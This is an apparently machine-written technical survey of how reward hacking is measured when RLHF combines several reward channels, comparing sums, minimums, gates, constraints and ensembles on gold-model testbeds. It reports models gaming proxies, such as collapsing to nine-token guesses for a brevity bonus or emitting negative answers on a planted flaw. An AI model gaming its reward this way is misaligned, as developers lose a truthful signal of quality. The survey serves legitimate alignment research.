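# Measuring the gap between trained reward and true quality when comparing ways of combining rewards

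## Combined rewards and what it means to exploit them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model using scores for its responses. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes three steps. Developers start with a language model that can follow instructions. They then collect human preferences, typically by asking people which of two responses to the same prompt is better, and train a second network, the reward model, to predict those judgements. Finally, they adjust the language model so that the reward model scores its responses higher. For maths problems and code, a program can check the answer, and the test result can replace the reward model's score.

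Developers often score answers on more than one quality, such as correctness and brevity, or helpfulness and harmlessness. The separate signal for each quality is called a reward channel. Training algorithms maximize a single number, so an aggregation rule combines the channels into one. The choice of rule can determine the outcome of training. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on hard maths problems, with one point for a correct answer and one for staying under 200 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). By the end, the average response was nine tokens long, a bare guess. Given four attempts at each held-out problem, the model solved 14% of them, compared with 48% for the same model trained on correctness alone.

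Would another rule have been exploited less? Published verdicts diverge, and much of the divergence comes from how each study measures exploitation.

### Optimizing a policy against a score

A policy is the language model seen as a probability distribution $\pi(y\mid x)$ over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$. The usual reward model gives each response a score $r(x,y)$, and developers fit the scores to the preference data with the Bradley–Terry model, under which the probability that a rater picks $y_1$ over $y_2$ is

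$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A lead of 2.2 points corresponds to a 90% chance of winning the comparison. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so, as Lambert points out, adding the same constant to every score doesn't change any prediction. A reward model's zero point is therefore arbitrary.

The simplest way to optimize against a score is best-of-n: draw $n$ responses from the policy, score them all, keep the best. Nothing in the network changes. PPO (proximal policy optimization) does change the network, in many small updates that raise the probability of responses that scored better than expected, where the expectation comes from an additional learned network. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) drops that additional network. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and computes for each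 one an advantage,

$$\text{adv}_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s_r},$$

where $\bar r$ and $s_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Responses with a positive advantage become more likely and the rest less so.

To say how far optimization has moved a policy from its starting point $\pi_{\text{init}}$, researchers use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here called the KL distance: the average of $\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y\mid x)}$ over responses drawn from the trained policy, in units called nats. A policy that always gives one particular response, which the starting policy gave one time in a thousand, lies about 6.9 nats away. Many training runs include a KL penalty, which replaces the reward $R$ by

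$$R(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y\mid x)},$$

so that a larger $\beta$ holds the policy closer to where it started.

The proxy reward is the number that training maximizes. When there are several reward channels, it is the output of the aggregation rule. The gold signal is the measure that a study treats as true quality and does not optimize directly. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the characteristic pattern, in which the proxy reward keeps rising during optimization while the gold signal rises, peaks and then falls. Overoptimization is the part after the peak.

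### The rules as formulas

The most common rule is the weighted sum, $\sum_k w_k R_k$, with weights that the developer fixes in advance. The weights determine how much a high score on one channel can make up for a low score on another, but this tradeoff is hard to control. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) found in *GDPO* that when one channel is much easier than the others, the model often maximizes the easy one regardless of the weights.

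Some studies combine channels that all estimate the same quantity. They train several reward models on the same preferences with different random seeds, hoping that the models err in different places, and call the set an ensemble. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for an ensemble of $k$ reward models: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement,

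$$\frac1k\sum_i R_i,\qquad \min_i R_i,\qquad \frac1k\sum_i R_i-\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(R_1,\dots,R_k).$$

Suppose three reward models score a response 1, 3 and 5. The mean is 3, the same as for a response that all three score 3. The minimum is 1, and the penalized mean with $\lambda=0.5$ is about 1.7. If the 5 is one model's error, only the mean gives the policy the full benefit of that error. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) used a close variant of the penalized mean that subtracts the standard deviation instead of the variance.

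Eisenstein and colleagues also noticed that a minimum over Bradley–Terry models can be meaningless. For example, if one model scores responses $a$ and $b$ at 2 and 0, and a second scores them at 1 and 2, the minimum is 1 for $a$ and 0 for $b$, so $a$ ranks higher. Subtracting 3 from both of the second model's scores doesn't change its fit to the preference data, but the minimum becomes −2 for $a$ and −1 for $b$, so $b$ ranks higher. The mean ranks $a$ higher in both cases. They therefore added a term to reward-model training that pulls the two scores in each preference pair toward a sum of zero, so that the constant added to a model's scores is no longer arbitrary.

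Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, proposed a sum that behaves like a logical AND. They choose a reference response for each property, with score $r_i^{\text{ref}}(x)$, and maximize

$$\sum_i\log\sigma\big(r_i(x,y)-r_i^{\text{ref}}(x)\big).$$

Each $\sigma(\cdot)$ is the probability that a rater would prefer $y$ to the reference on property $i$. The sum of their logarithms is the log-probability that $y$ is good on every property, provided that the judgements are independent given the prompt and response. In the paper's worked example, one response beats its references with probability 0.9 on both properties, and another does so with probabilities 0.45 and 0.99. Their raw scores add up to the same total (about 4.4), so a plain sum ranks them equally. The transformed sum ranks the balanced response higher, because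 its probabilities multiply to 0.81 and the other's to 0.45.

A gate makes credit on one channel conditional on another. In the general form that Liu and colleagues give, channel $R_k$ counts only when a more important channel $R_l$ reaches a threshold $t$, and is zero otherwise. Li and colleagues write theirs for a primary channel $P$ and an auxiliary channel $A$, both 0 or 1, as

$$P\cdot\frac{1+\lambda A}{1+\lambda},\qquad \lambda>0.$$

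A gate gives no reward without $P$, and the auxiliary channel adds a bonus only when $P$ is present. The practitioner account *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that gating behavioural rewards behind correctness stopped the reward hacking in its runs. It also warns that when correctness is near zero on almost every response, the gate blocks all reward and the model has nothing to learn from.

The last rule in common use is a constraint. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, maximize one average reward $v_0$ subject to the others reaching thresholds, $v_i\ge\theta_i$, by solving

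$$\max_\pi\min_{\mu\ge0}\;v_0+\sum_i\mu_i\,(v_i-\theta_i).$$

The multiplier $\mu_i$ grows while channel $i$ is below its threshold and shrinks toward zero once the channel is above it. At any moment the policy is maximizing a weighted sum of the rewards, but the weights change during training. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) writes the constrained problem as one aggregated reward minus the KL penalty. The aggregated reward puts fixed weights on the soft objectives and learned multipliers on the constrained ones.

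### Four responses to one prompt

One problem in Li and colleagues is to find the remainder when $46^{925}$ is divided by 21, which is 4. Let $P=1$ if the final answer is right and $A=1$ if the response is under 200 tokens. Four responses cover the combinations of $P$ and $A$: a short correct derivation, a correct derivation of 205 tokens, a bare "1", and a long derivation with a wrong answer. The gate here has $\lambda=1$.

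| Response | $P$ | $A$ | Sum $(P+A)/2$ | Minimum $\min(P,A)$ | Gate $P(1+A)/2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and brief | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Correct only | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Brief only | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three rules rank the short correct answer highest, but they differ on the middle rows. The sum ties the long correct derivation with the bare wrong guess. The minimum ties both of them with the response that fails on everything. Only the gate separates the long correct derivation from the guess.

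If these four responses formed one GRPO group, the long correct derivation would have an advantage of 0 under the sum, −0.58 under the minimum and +0.30 under the gate. The bare guess would have advantages of 0, −0.58 and −0.90, respectively. The minimum therefore pushes the policy away from a right answer as hard as from a wrong one.

A weighted sum such as $0.9P+0.1A$ ranks the four responses in the sensible order, with scores of 1, 0.9, 0.1 and 0, but it can still strongly reinforce a brief wrong response on a hard prompt. Suppose that none of a group of eight responses is correct and one is brief. The brief response gets a reward of 0.1 and the others get 0, and after GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the brief response has an advantage of $\sqrt7\approx2.65$. The advantage would be the same with a brevity weight of 0.5 or 0.001. Li and colleagues give this as the reason no fixed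 weight is safe on a set of prompts that includes hard ones. The gate scores all eight responses 0, so the prompt doesn't change the policy. This is safer, but it also leads to the problem that *What Broke & Why* describes.

Standardization hides other distinctions too. Liu and colleagues list the possible groups of two responses when the reward is the unweighted sum of two yes-or-no channels. Totals of 0 and 1, 0 and 2, and 1 and 2 all yield the same pair of advantages, so a response that satisfies both channels is reinforced no more strongly than one that satisfies a single channel.

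### What studies report as exploitation

Five quantities turn up in the literature under this heading, and they do not measure the same thing.

The reward–gold gap is the proxy reward minus the gold signal. Gao and colleagues interpret it as how far the actual reward falls short of the predicted reward, and therefore as a sign of how much the policy is exploiting the proxy.

A second quantity is how far the gold signal falls from its peak. Moskovitz and colleagues call the proxy value at which this decline begins a proxy point. They trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to continue dialogues under two channels, and found that the best joint point differed from the two points they found by optimizing each channel alone. A rule that achieves nothing scores very well on this measure, because gold never falls if training stalls at the starting policy. The gap has the same weakness.

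Comparing gold scores at a fixed budget avoids that problem. Coste and colleagues compare the final gold score after best-of-12,500 sampling or after 3,000 PPO steps, so a rule that stalls scores poorly. But a low score can then come from exploiting the proxy, failing to learn, or both.

Win rate is the share of prompts on which an evaluator ranks the trained policy's response above a comparison response. Eisenstein and colleagues use a sample from the starting policy as the comparison. Wang and colleagues use a stricter test, in which a response must beat the 85th percentile of the starting policy's responses to win on helpfulness and the 95th percentile to win on harmlessness. Win rates are easy to compare because they always lie between 0 and 1, but they don't measure how much better each winning response is.

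The most concrete of the five is the rate of a named bad behaviour. In one of their settings, Li and colleagues deliberately introduced a flaw by rewarding the policy for negative final answers, though only about 5% of the problems have a negative answer. Under the plain sum, the share of negative answers from the 1.7-billion-parameter model rose from 0.7% to 99.9%. A figure like that is hard to dispute, but measuring it requires knowing in advance which behaviour to count, which Li and colleagues did because they had planted it.

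### Why the raw gap does not carry over between rules

Suppose a policy is correct on 20% of prompts and brief on 10%, and training makes it brief every time without changing how often it is correct. If correctness is the gold signal, the gold signal stays the same. The proxy reward rises by 0.9 under the rule $P+A$ and by 0.45 under $(P+A)/2$, and the gap between proxy and gold widens by the same amount.

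GRPO subtracts the group mean from each reward and divides by the group standard deviation, so any constant factor cancels. Halving a combined reward therefore leaves the advantages unchanged and, with the same random seed, produces the same policy. Li and colleagues, who train with the halved version, call the scale "immaterial under the group z-score". A study that ranked rules by raw gap would still report the run with the halved reward as half as exploited.

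The cancellation comes from GRPO's standardization and does not hold for every algorithm. Dr.GRPO, a variant, subtracts the mean but does not divide, so halving the reward halves the step. With a KL penalty, the reward's scale also changes the optimal policy. Wang and colleagues note that this policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{init}}(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$, so halving the reward has the same effect on it as doubling $\beta$. Two rules that produce rewards on different scales may therefore have quite different effective penalties even when trained with the same $\beta$.

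Dividing each proxy reward by its standard deviation under the starting policy does not put all rules on one scale. If correctness and brevity are independent under the same starting policy, a policy whose every answer is correct and brief gains 3.4 standard deviations of proxy reward under the sum, 3.9 under the gate and 7 under the minimum. That policy exploits nothing and its gold signal is the same in all three cases, but its proxy gain under the minimum is twice its gain under the sum. Gao and colleagues can recentre and rescale their scores because each of their proxies is a model trained to predict the gold score. A gate on brevity doesn't estimate anything, so it has no natural scale. With a learned multiplier, proxy rewards aren't comparable even within a single run, since the same policy has a different proxy reward at step 1,000 than at step 100.

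The gold signal keeps the same units whichever rule produced the policy, so comparisons between rules have to be based on it. The gap is still useful within one run under one fixed rule, as a warning that the proxy reward has started to diverge from gold.

### Exploitation as a reversal of order

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, offer a definition that needs no common scale. Write $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ for the average reward that a policy earns under two reward functions. The pair is hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

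$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi').$$

In other words, moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ raises one reward and lowers the other. The paper's example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each truly worth 1. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because no choice of rooms that scores higher on it is truly worse. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms (1 against 0) but is truly worth less (1 against 2). Doubling either reward or adding a constant to it doesn't change how it ranks policies, so $P+A$ and $(P+A)/2$ are either both hackable or both unhackable.

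However, the definition is too strict to rank aggregation rules. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, two rewards are unhackable only if they order every policy identically or one of them is constant. Practically every aggregation rule, including the gate, is therefore hackable with respect to practically every gold signal. If correctness is the gold signal, the gate in the table gives 0.5 to a policy that is always correct at length but 0.6 to one that answers briefly and is right 60% of the time. The minimum produces a worse reversal, giving 0 to the policy that is always correct at length and 0.05 to a bare guess that is right one time in twenty.

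These reversals differ in size, which the yes-or-no definition doesn't capture. Under that gate, no policy scores higher than its rate of correct answers, so a policy that outscores the always-correct one must still be right more than half the time. The minimum and the plain sum set no comparable lower bound on accuracy. Li and colleagues use a narrower definition, in which an aggregate exhibits multi-reward hacking when every policy that maximizes it has a lower gold reward than some policy with a lower proxy reward. This definition describes perfect optimization, but real training stops short of that, at a point that depends on the algorithm, the penalty and the number of steps.

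An experiment that compares rules must therefore specify a gold signal, a measure of how hard each policy has been optimized, and a stopping point. If the gold signal is correctness, the bare guesser is a clear case of exploitation, but if the developer values brevity and correctness equally, the plain sum is itself the gold signal and no reversal can occur. Optimization must be measured because a rule can look robust only because its policy was optimized less. KL distance is the usual measure, though Gao and colleagues warned against using it to compare different optimization methods. The stopping point matters because, as Moskovitz and colleagues observe, the best weighting of several reward models holds only for a set training duration, so a sum tuned for a short run may be wrong for a long one.

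## A large reward model as the stand-in for truth

For a policy trained on human preferences, the natural gold signal is more human judgement. But a study of overoptimization has to score the policy at many points under every aggregation rule, and the differences between rules can be small, so it needs a great many judgements. In one experiment, Coste and colleagues drew 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and needed a gold score for all 12.5 million. Generating and scoring them took about 700 hours on A100 chips, and no team of raters could have read them all. Coste and colleagues also put the usual agreement rate between annotators at 60–75%, so a reliable human gold signal needs several opinions on each comparison.

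Gao and colleagues avoided both problems by treating the score of a large reward model, trained on human comparisons, as the truth. They then trained smaller reward models to imitate it. This gold model always gives the same response the same score, and querying it at every checkpoint only requires running a network. Researchers can also control the rate of label errors. Because they know the correct labels, they can make exactly a quarter of the training labels wrong by flipping a quarter of them.

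The difference in size is deliberate. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a small model imitating a large one simulates the developer's real situation, in which a large reward model imitates something even larger, the human rater.

### The 2022 testbed

Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter gold model that OpenAI had trained for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. The policy generated pairs of responses to the same prompts, and they always labelled the response with the higher gold score as preferred. They held back 10% of the resulting 100,000 pairs for testing and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They also trained two smaller proxies, but dropped them because their accuracy was close to chance. They then optimized a policy, usually one of 1.2 billion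 parameters, against each remaining proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO, and tracked the gold score during optimization.

To make the scores comparable, Gao and colleagues shifted each reward model's scores so that the starting policy averaged 0, and scaled the gold scores to have a variance of 1. The training labels always favored the response with the higher gold score, so a lead of 0.1 produced the same label as a lead of 5, and training did not calibrate the proxies' confidence. They therefore rescaled each proxy to match the gold model's preference probabilities on a validation set.

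With best-of-n, the KL distance follows from $n$ alone:

$$\mathrm{KL}=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

Drawing 1,000 responses corresponds to about 5.9 nats, and drawing 60,000 to about 10. A single batch of responses is enough to trace the whole curve. Rank the $N$ responses to a prompt by proxy score, from lowest to highest, and let $g_j$ be the gold score of the response in position $j$. The expected gold score of best-of-n is then

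$$\sum_{j=n}^{N} w_j\,g_j,\qquad w_j=\binom{j-1}{n-1}\Big/\binom{N}{n}.$$

The weight $w_j$ is the probability that the response in position $j$ has the highest proxy score in a random subset of $n$ responses.

Gao and colleagues found that simple curves with two fitted coefficients, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, fit the gold score well as a function of $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$. (This $\beta$ is not the coefficient of the KL penalty.) The rest of the table follows from the two formulas by calculus.

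| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gold score | $d(\alpha-\beta d)$ | $d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$ |
| Distance at the peak | $d=\alpha/2\beta$ | $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ |
| Gold score at the peak | $\alpha^2/4\beta$ | $\beta e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ |
| Distance at which all gain is gone | $d=\alpha/\beta$ | $d=e^{\alpha/\beta}$ |

For example, if $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$, the gold score under best-of-n peaks at $d=2.5$, which is 6.25 nats or about 1,400 samples. The policy is then 1.25 standard deviations better than at the start, but by 25 nats that gain would be gone. The gain always disappears at four times the KL distance of the peak under the best-of-n formula, and at about 7.4 times under the reinforcement learning formula, so the decline is slower with reinforcement learning. As Gao and colleagues acknowledge, the reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close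 to the starting policy, because its slope there is infinite.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data only up to $n=1{,}000$. When they then extended the experiment to $n=60{,}000$, the formula predicted the new part of the curve well. They never found a satisfactory formula for the proxy scores.

### What α and β measure

The coefficient $\alpha$ is the gain in gold score per unit of $d$ before any decline sets in. It is lower than the corresponding slope for the proxy score, and Gao and colleagues attribute the shortfall to noise. Suppose that the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and that both are normally distributed with mean zero. If optimization selects a response with proxy score $s$, its expected gold score is

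$$s\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}.$$

When the two variances are equal, each point of proxy reward adds half a point of gold reward. This effect is called regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. It makes the gold reward rise more slowly than the proxy reward, but it cannot make the gold reward fall.

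The fall comes from $\beta$, which Gao and colleagues associate mostly with extremal Goodhart, the failure of a proxy on responses unlike those it learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a proxy may learn that longer is better without limit, and a policy optimized hard enough will produce answers beyond the length where that holds. In their experiments, $\beta$ shrank smoothly as the proxies grew, roughly with the logarithm of their size. In the reinforcement learning runs, $\alpha$ was nearly the same for all sizes, so larger proxies helped almost entirely by making the peak later and higher. The split between noise and extrapolation is an interpretation of the fitted curves, and no experiment in the paper isolates either cause.

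The amount of training data also mattered. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance, and more training passes over the same pairs did not help. Above that threshold, more data improved the gold score, but Gao and colleagues could not find a simple law for how $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on it. Policy size had little effect on overoptimization. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL distance.

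### The first comparison of aggregation rules

Each policy in those experiments had a single proxy, so the results didn't show how to combine several. Coste and colleagues studied that a year later with models that anyone could download. Their gold model was a 7-billion-parameter reward model from AlpacaFarm, a public dataset and toolkit for studying RLHF, and their policy had 1.4 billion parameters. In the main experiments, they trained five proxies, each with 44 million parameters, on the same 46,000 prompts. The proxies differed only in the random seed, which set the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the training data. Coste and colleagues ran everything twice, once with the gold model's labels intact and once with 25% of them flipped to imitate disagreement between annotators.

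They compared the mean, the minimum and the variance-penalized mean with the average result of optimizing a single proxy. Under best-of-n, all three rules improved the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. The minimum and the penalized mean never overoptimized, and the mean did so only with noisy labels.

Most of the gain came from having five models, not from combining them conservatively. With noisy labels and best-of-n, the mean beat a single proxy on 57.8% of prompts, the minimum on 58.3% and the penalized mean on 58.2%, with standard deviations of about one point. The three rules performed almost equally well even though the mean was past its peak.

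The clean-label result is also weaker evidence for the mean than it looks, because a rule can do well on clean labels without being good at preventing overoptimization. When Coste and colleagues reproduced Gao's curves with single proxies, they added label noise because overoptimization was hard to observe without it at the values of $n$ they could feasibly use.

The rules differed more clearly under PPO. With 7-million-parameter proxies and noisy labels, the policy trained on the mean beat the single-proxy policies on 50.8% of prompts, which is no improvement, while the minimum reached 57.9% and the penalized mean 59.0%. Without a KL penalty, the minimum and the penalized mean reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a small KL penalty eliminated the rest. With noisy labels, the variance among the 44-million-parameter proxies grew about 2.5-fold during training on the mean,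 but only by about 20% under the penalized mean. This suggests that the mean did worse because its policy drifted toward responses that some of the proxies overrated.

All of these win rates came from the same gold model that supplied the labels, so they are not an independent check on the gold scores.

More recent theory suggests that the three rules are less distinct than the comparison makes them look. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all of them from one expression. For an ensemble of $k$ equally trusted models it is

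$$-\beta\log\Big(\frac1k\sum_{i}e^{-R_i/\beta}\Big),$$

where $\beta$ is now the coefficient of the KL penalty. As $\beta$ grows the expression approaches the mean, and as $\beta$ shrinks to zero it approaches the minimum. Cutting off its expansion after the second term gives the mean minus the variance divided by $2\beta$, which is the penalized mean with $\lambda=1/2\beta$. For scores of 1, 3 and 5 and $\beta=1$, the full expression gives 1.96 and the truncated one 1.67. On this account, choosing among the three rules amounts to choosing a degree of pessimism, and a policy under a strong KL penalty needs less of it.

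### Rebuilding a gold score from simple features

A gold model can test rules for combining channels that measure different things, such as length and relevance, as well as ensembles, which combine several estimates of one quantity. For such channels, the gold model's single score must weigh them sensibly against each other. Kim and Seo (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, tried to find a proxy reward, written as a formula of interpretable features, that a policy could maximize without ever lowering the gold score. Their gold model was StarlingRM-34B, a public reward model. It labelled no training data because the formula didn't need training.

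They built the formula up from four features. Length is the number of words divided by 100. Non-repetition is the share of three-word sequences in the response that are distinct. Relevance is the similarity between prompt and response according to a text-retrieval model, and the last feature is the response's similarity to a reference answer, by the same method. The final reward is piecewise:

$$R=\begin{cases}\text{length}\times\text{non-repetition}\times\text{relevance} & \text{if the prompt is open-ended}\\[2pt] \text{non-repetition}\times\text{similarity to reference} & \text{if it is closed-ended}\end{cases}$$

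GPT-4 sorted the prompts into open-ended ones, such as a request for advice on making a good first impression, and closed-ended ones, such as a question about the number of films in a series. Kim and Seo agreed with about 83% of its decisions in a sample of 100. The switch resembles a gate, but it depends only on the prompt, so the policy can't flip it.

Kim and Seo trained 7-billion-parameter policies with PPO for up to 5,000 steps on prompts from the Anthropic-HH and AlpacaFarm datasets. They recorded the average proxy and gold scores every 500 steps, then computed the rank correlation between the two. A value of 1 means the gold score rose whenever the proxy score did.

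| Reward | Anthropic-HH | AlpacaFarm |
|---|---|---|
| Length | −0.66 | −0.58 |
| Length × non-repetition | 0.05 | 0.63 |
| Length × non-repetition × relevance | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Piecewise reward | 0.99 | 0.97 |

Length alone raised the gold score for the first 1,000 to 1,500 steps and lowered it after that. An earlier study on length stopped at 400 steps, which would have been too early to see this decline.

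These correlations rest on about ten checkpoints per run, where 0.99 means roughly one neighbouring pair is out of order. They also ignore the size of the improvement, so a reward that raises the gold score slowly but steadily gets a very high correlation. On AlpacaFarm, with GPT-4 as the judge, the piecewise reward's policy had a win rate of 37.2% against a fixed opponent, compared with 41.5% for the policy trained without the switch. The switch did protect performance on Super-NaturalInstructions, a collection of conventional language tasks, where the piecewise reward kept the starting policy's score of 34.9 while the version without the switch fell to 22.6. Assigning prompts to the two types at random gave 28.4, so the sorting itself contributed.

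Kim and Seo also compared multiplying the features with adding them, which is close to asking which aggregation rule is exploited least. Multiplying is stricter, because a response that repeats itself endlessly gets little credit for its length. It produced shorter answers than adding (165 tokens against 199), a slightly higher win rate (37.2% against 36.2%) and a higher score on the language tasks (34.9 against 31.4). The differences are consistent but modest, and they come from one formula on one dataset.

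### The design in 2025 and 2026

Gao's and Coste's models are small and old by current standards, and their specific coefficients and percentages are now mainly of historical interest, but the experimental design is still in use. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) follows it closely, using an 8-billion-parameter gold model both to label the training pairs and to determine the win rates. That gold model agrees with held-out preference labels 75.2% of the time. The paper presents this as high, and it is for such data, but the model standing in for truth still differs from the recorded preference on about one pair in four.

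Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) scaled up the testbed in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* to answer the question about data that Gao and colleagues had left open. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, and their proxies have 0.6 to 4 billion. They formed 300,000 comparisons from 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and labelled the comparisons either without noise or with random errors that are more likely when the two gold scores are close.

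Their theory treats optimization as picking the best of many normally distributed candidates, whose gold scores have standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL distance of at most $K$, the gain in gold score cannot exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the fraction of all candidate responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The first term in the minimum reproduces Gao's square-root rise. The second comes from counting. A set of $M$ comparisons mentions at most $2M$ responses, about $2pM$ of them relevant to the prompt, and the best of $N$ normal draws exceeds the average by about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$. Responses that no comparison mentions can't contribute, because the data contain no information about them.

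The formula fits the experiments closely, with $R^2$ between 97% and 99%. It implies steep diminishing returns from more data: with $p=1$, going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by only about 10%. It also helps in choosing how far to optimize when comparing rules, because beyond a KL distance of about $\log(pM)$, the preference data can't support further improvement under any rule.

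The design has also spread from reward models that output a number to language models that read two responses and name the better one. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained a 32-billion-parameter gold judge on pairs of Reddit stories, treating the story with more votes as the better one. The gold judge then relabelled other story pairs, and proxy judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters learned from its labels. Some proxies gave a verdict immediately, while others reasoned first. The policies were trained with online DPO, in which the policy writes two stories, the proxy picks one, and an update makes the winner more likely relative to the loser.

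The reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often on a fixed test set, but in seven of eight matched settings, the judges that answered immediately trained the policy with the higher peak gold rating. The fixed test set could not have shown this. It was found by collecting gold ratings every ten training steps, which the design makes practical.

Fu and Xue (2026) propose an alternative to the ensemble rules in *UMM-RM*. They start from a mixture-of-experts reward model, a network with parallel blocks called experts. One expert processes every token, and seven others each process only some. After training the model on preferences, Fu and Xue average the experts' weights into a single ordinary network, so the combining happens inside the model instead of on its scores. The result runs as fast as one reward model, whereas an ensemble of four takes about four times as long.

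The gold signal came from a 13-billion-parameter reward model, which did not label any data. It was trained on the same human preference data as the proxies, so any bias in the human labels can end up in all of them. In Gao's design, by contrast, a proxy is wrong when it departs from the gold model.

With an ordinary reward model, this gold score rose early in PPO training and then collapsed. With UMM-RM it also declined after its peak, but stayed much higher. The versions with four or six of the seven alternating experts active during training generally scored above the mean, minimum and penalized-mean ensembles. Fu and Xue then used GPT-4.1 nano, a small commercial model, to compare the final policies. The results differed from the gold score on one point, because the four-expert version lost to the mean ensemble more often than it won (17.1% against 11.8%, with the rest ties).

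The same comparisons give indirect evidence of how the ensemble rules rank, since Fu and Xue did not compare the three ensemble policies with each other. The six-expert version's wins exceeded its losses by about 4 percentage points against the mean, 10 against the penalized mean and 17 against the minimum, which suggests that the mean is the best of the three and the minimum the worst. In Coste's PPO runs with 7-million-parameter proxies and noisy labels, however, the mean came last.

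### Errors that the gold model cannot reveal

What a developer wants is a policy that does what people intend. The distance between a proxy and that intention has two parts:

$$\text{proxy}-\text{intent}=(\text{proxy}-\text{gold})+(\text{gold}-\text{intent}).$$

The testbed measures the first part and assumes that the second is zero. Gao and colleagues call the missing second part "the main limitation of this work" and give the example of a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. The raters' labels were the ground truth in that case, and they were wrong. Kim and Seo likewise concede that their gold model is not guaranteed to mimic the truth.

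The omission matters when comparing aggregation rules because it affects some rules more than others. Suppose that human raters, and therefore the gold model, overrate a confident tone. Five proxies that learn from the gold model's labels will all overrate it too. Taking the minimum of their scores offers no protection because all five are high, and the problem won't show up in the experiment because the gold score is also high. Coste's flipped labels do not fill this gap. The flips are random, so they are likely to cause different mistakes in different proxies, which are the mistakes an ensemble handles best. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that scores alone cannot identify an error that every judge shares, so further analysis of the proxies' scores would not help either.

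Signs of the second part appear even in the original data. One prompt in Gao and colleagues' paper is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 responses was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 30,000 was a sentence describing potholes as a structural vulnerability that lets water in and damages passing vehicles. Its gold score was 0.55, so the extra optimization raised the gold score even though it replaced the correct answer.

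One riddle is weak evidence, but Kim and Seo in effect tested the gold model directly by training a policy on it. This policy had the highest win rate on AlpacaFarm, 44.0%, but its score on the conventional language tasks was 17.3, about half the starting policy's 34.9. That benchmark measures overlap with a reference answer and so gives long responses lower scores, which may exaggerate the loss in quality. Still, the drop suggests that the gold score does not capture everything that makes a response good.

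The most careful check comes from Raychev and colleagues, who state that their ranking holds only relative to their gold judge. Like the proxies it rated as better trainers, that judge answers immediately, without reasoning, and it belongs to the same model family. They therefore had a different, much larger judge compare a sample of the stories. With a policy and proxies of 4 billion parameters each, the gold judge had put the immediate-answer policy 135 Elo points ahead at its peak, which on the conventional scale means winning about 69% of comparisons. The larger judge preferred that policy in only 17 of 40 comparisons, and in 42 of 80 across two settings, which is compatible with no difference. The check therefore did not clearly support the ranking, but 40 comparisons per setting are too few to overturn it, and the larger judge also came from the same family.

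In the same 4-billion setting, 94% of the top-rated stories from the immediate-answer policy began with the same line. The gold judge compared stories in pairs for the same prompt, so it could not penalize this repetition, which a person who read ten of the stories would have noticed.

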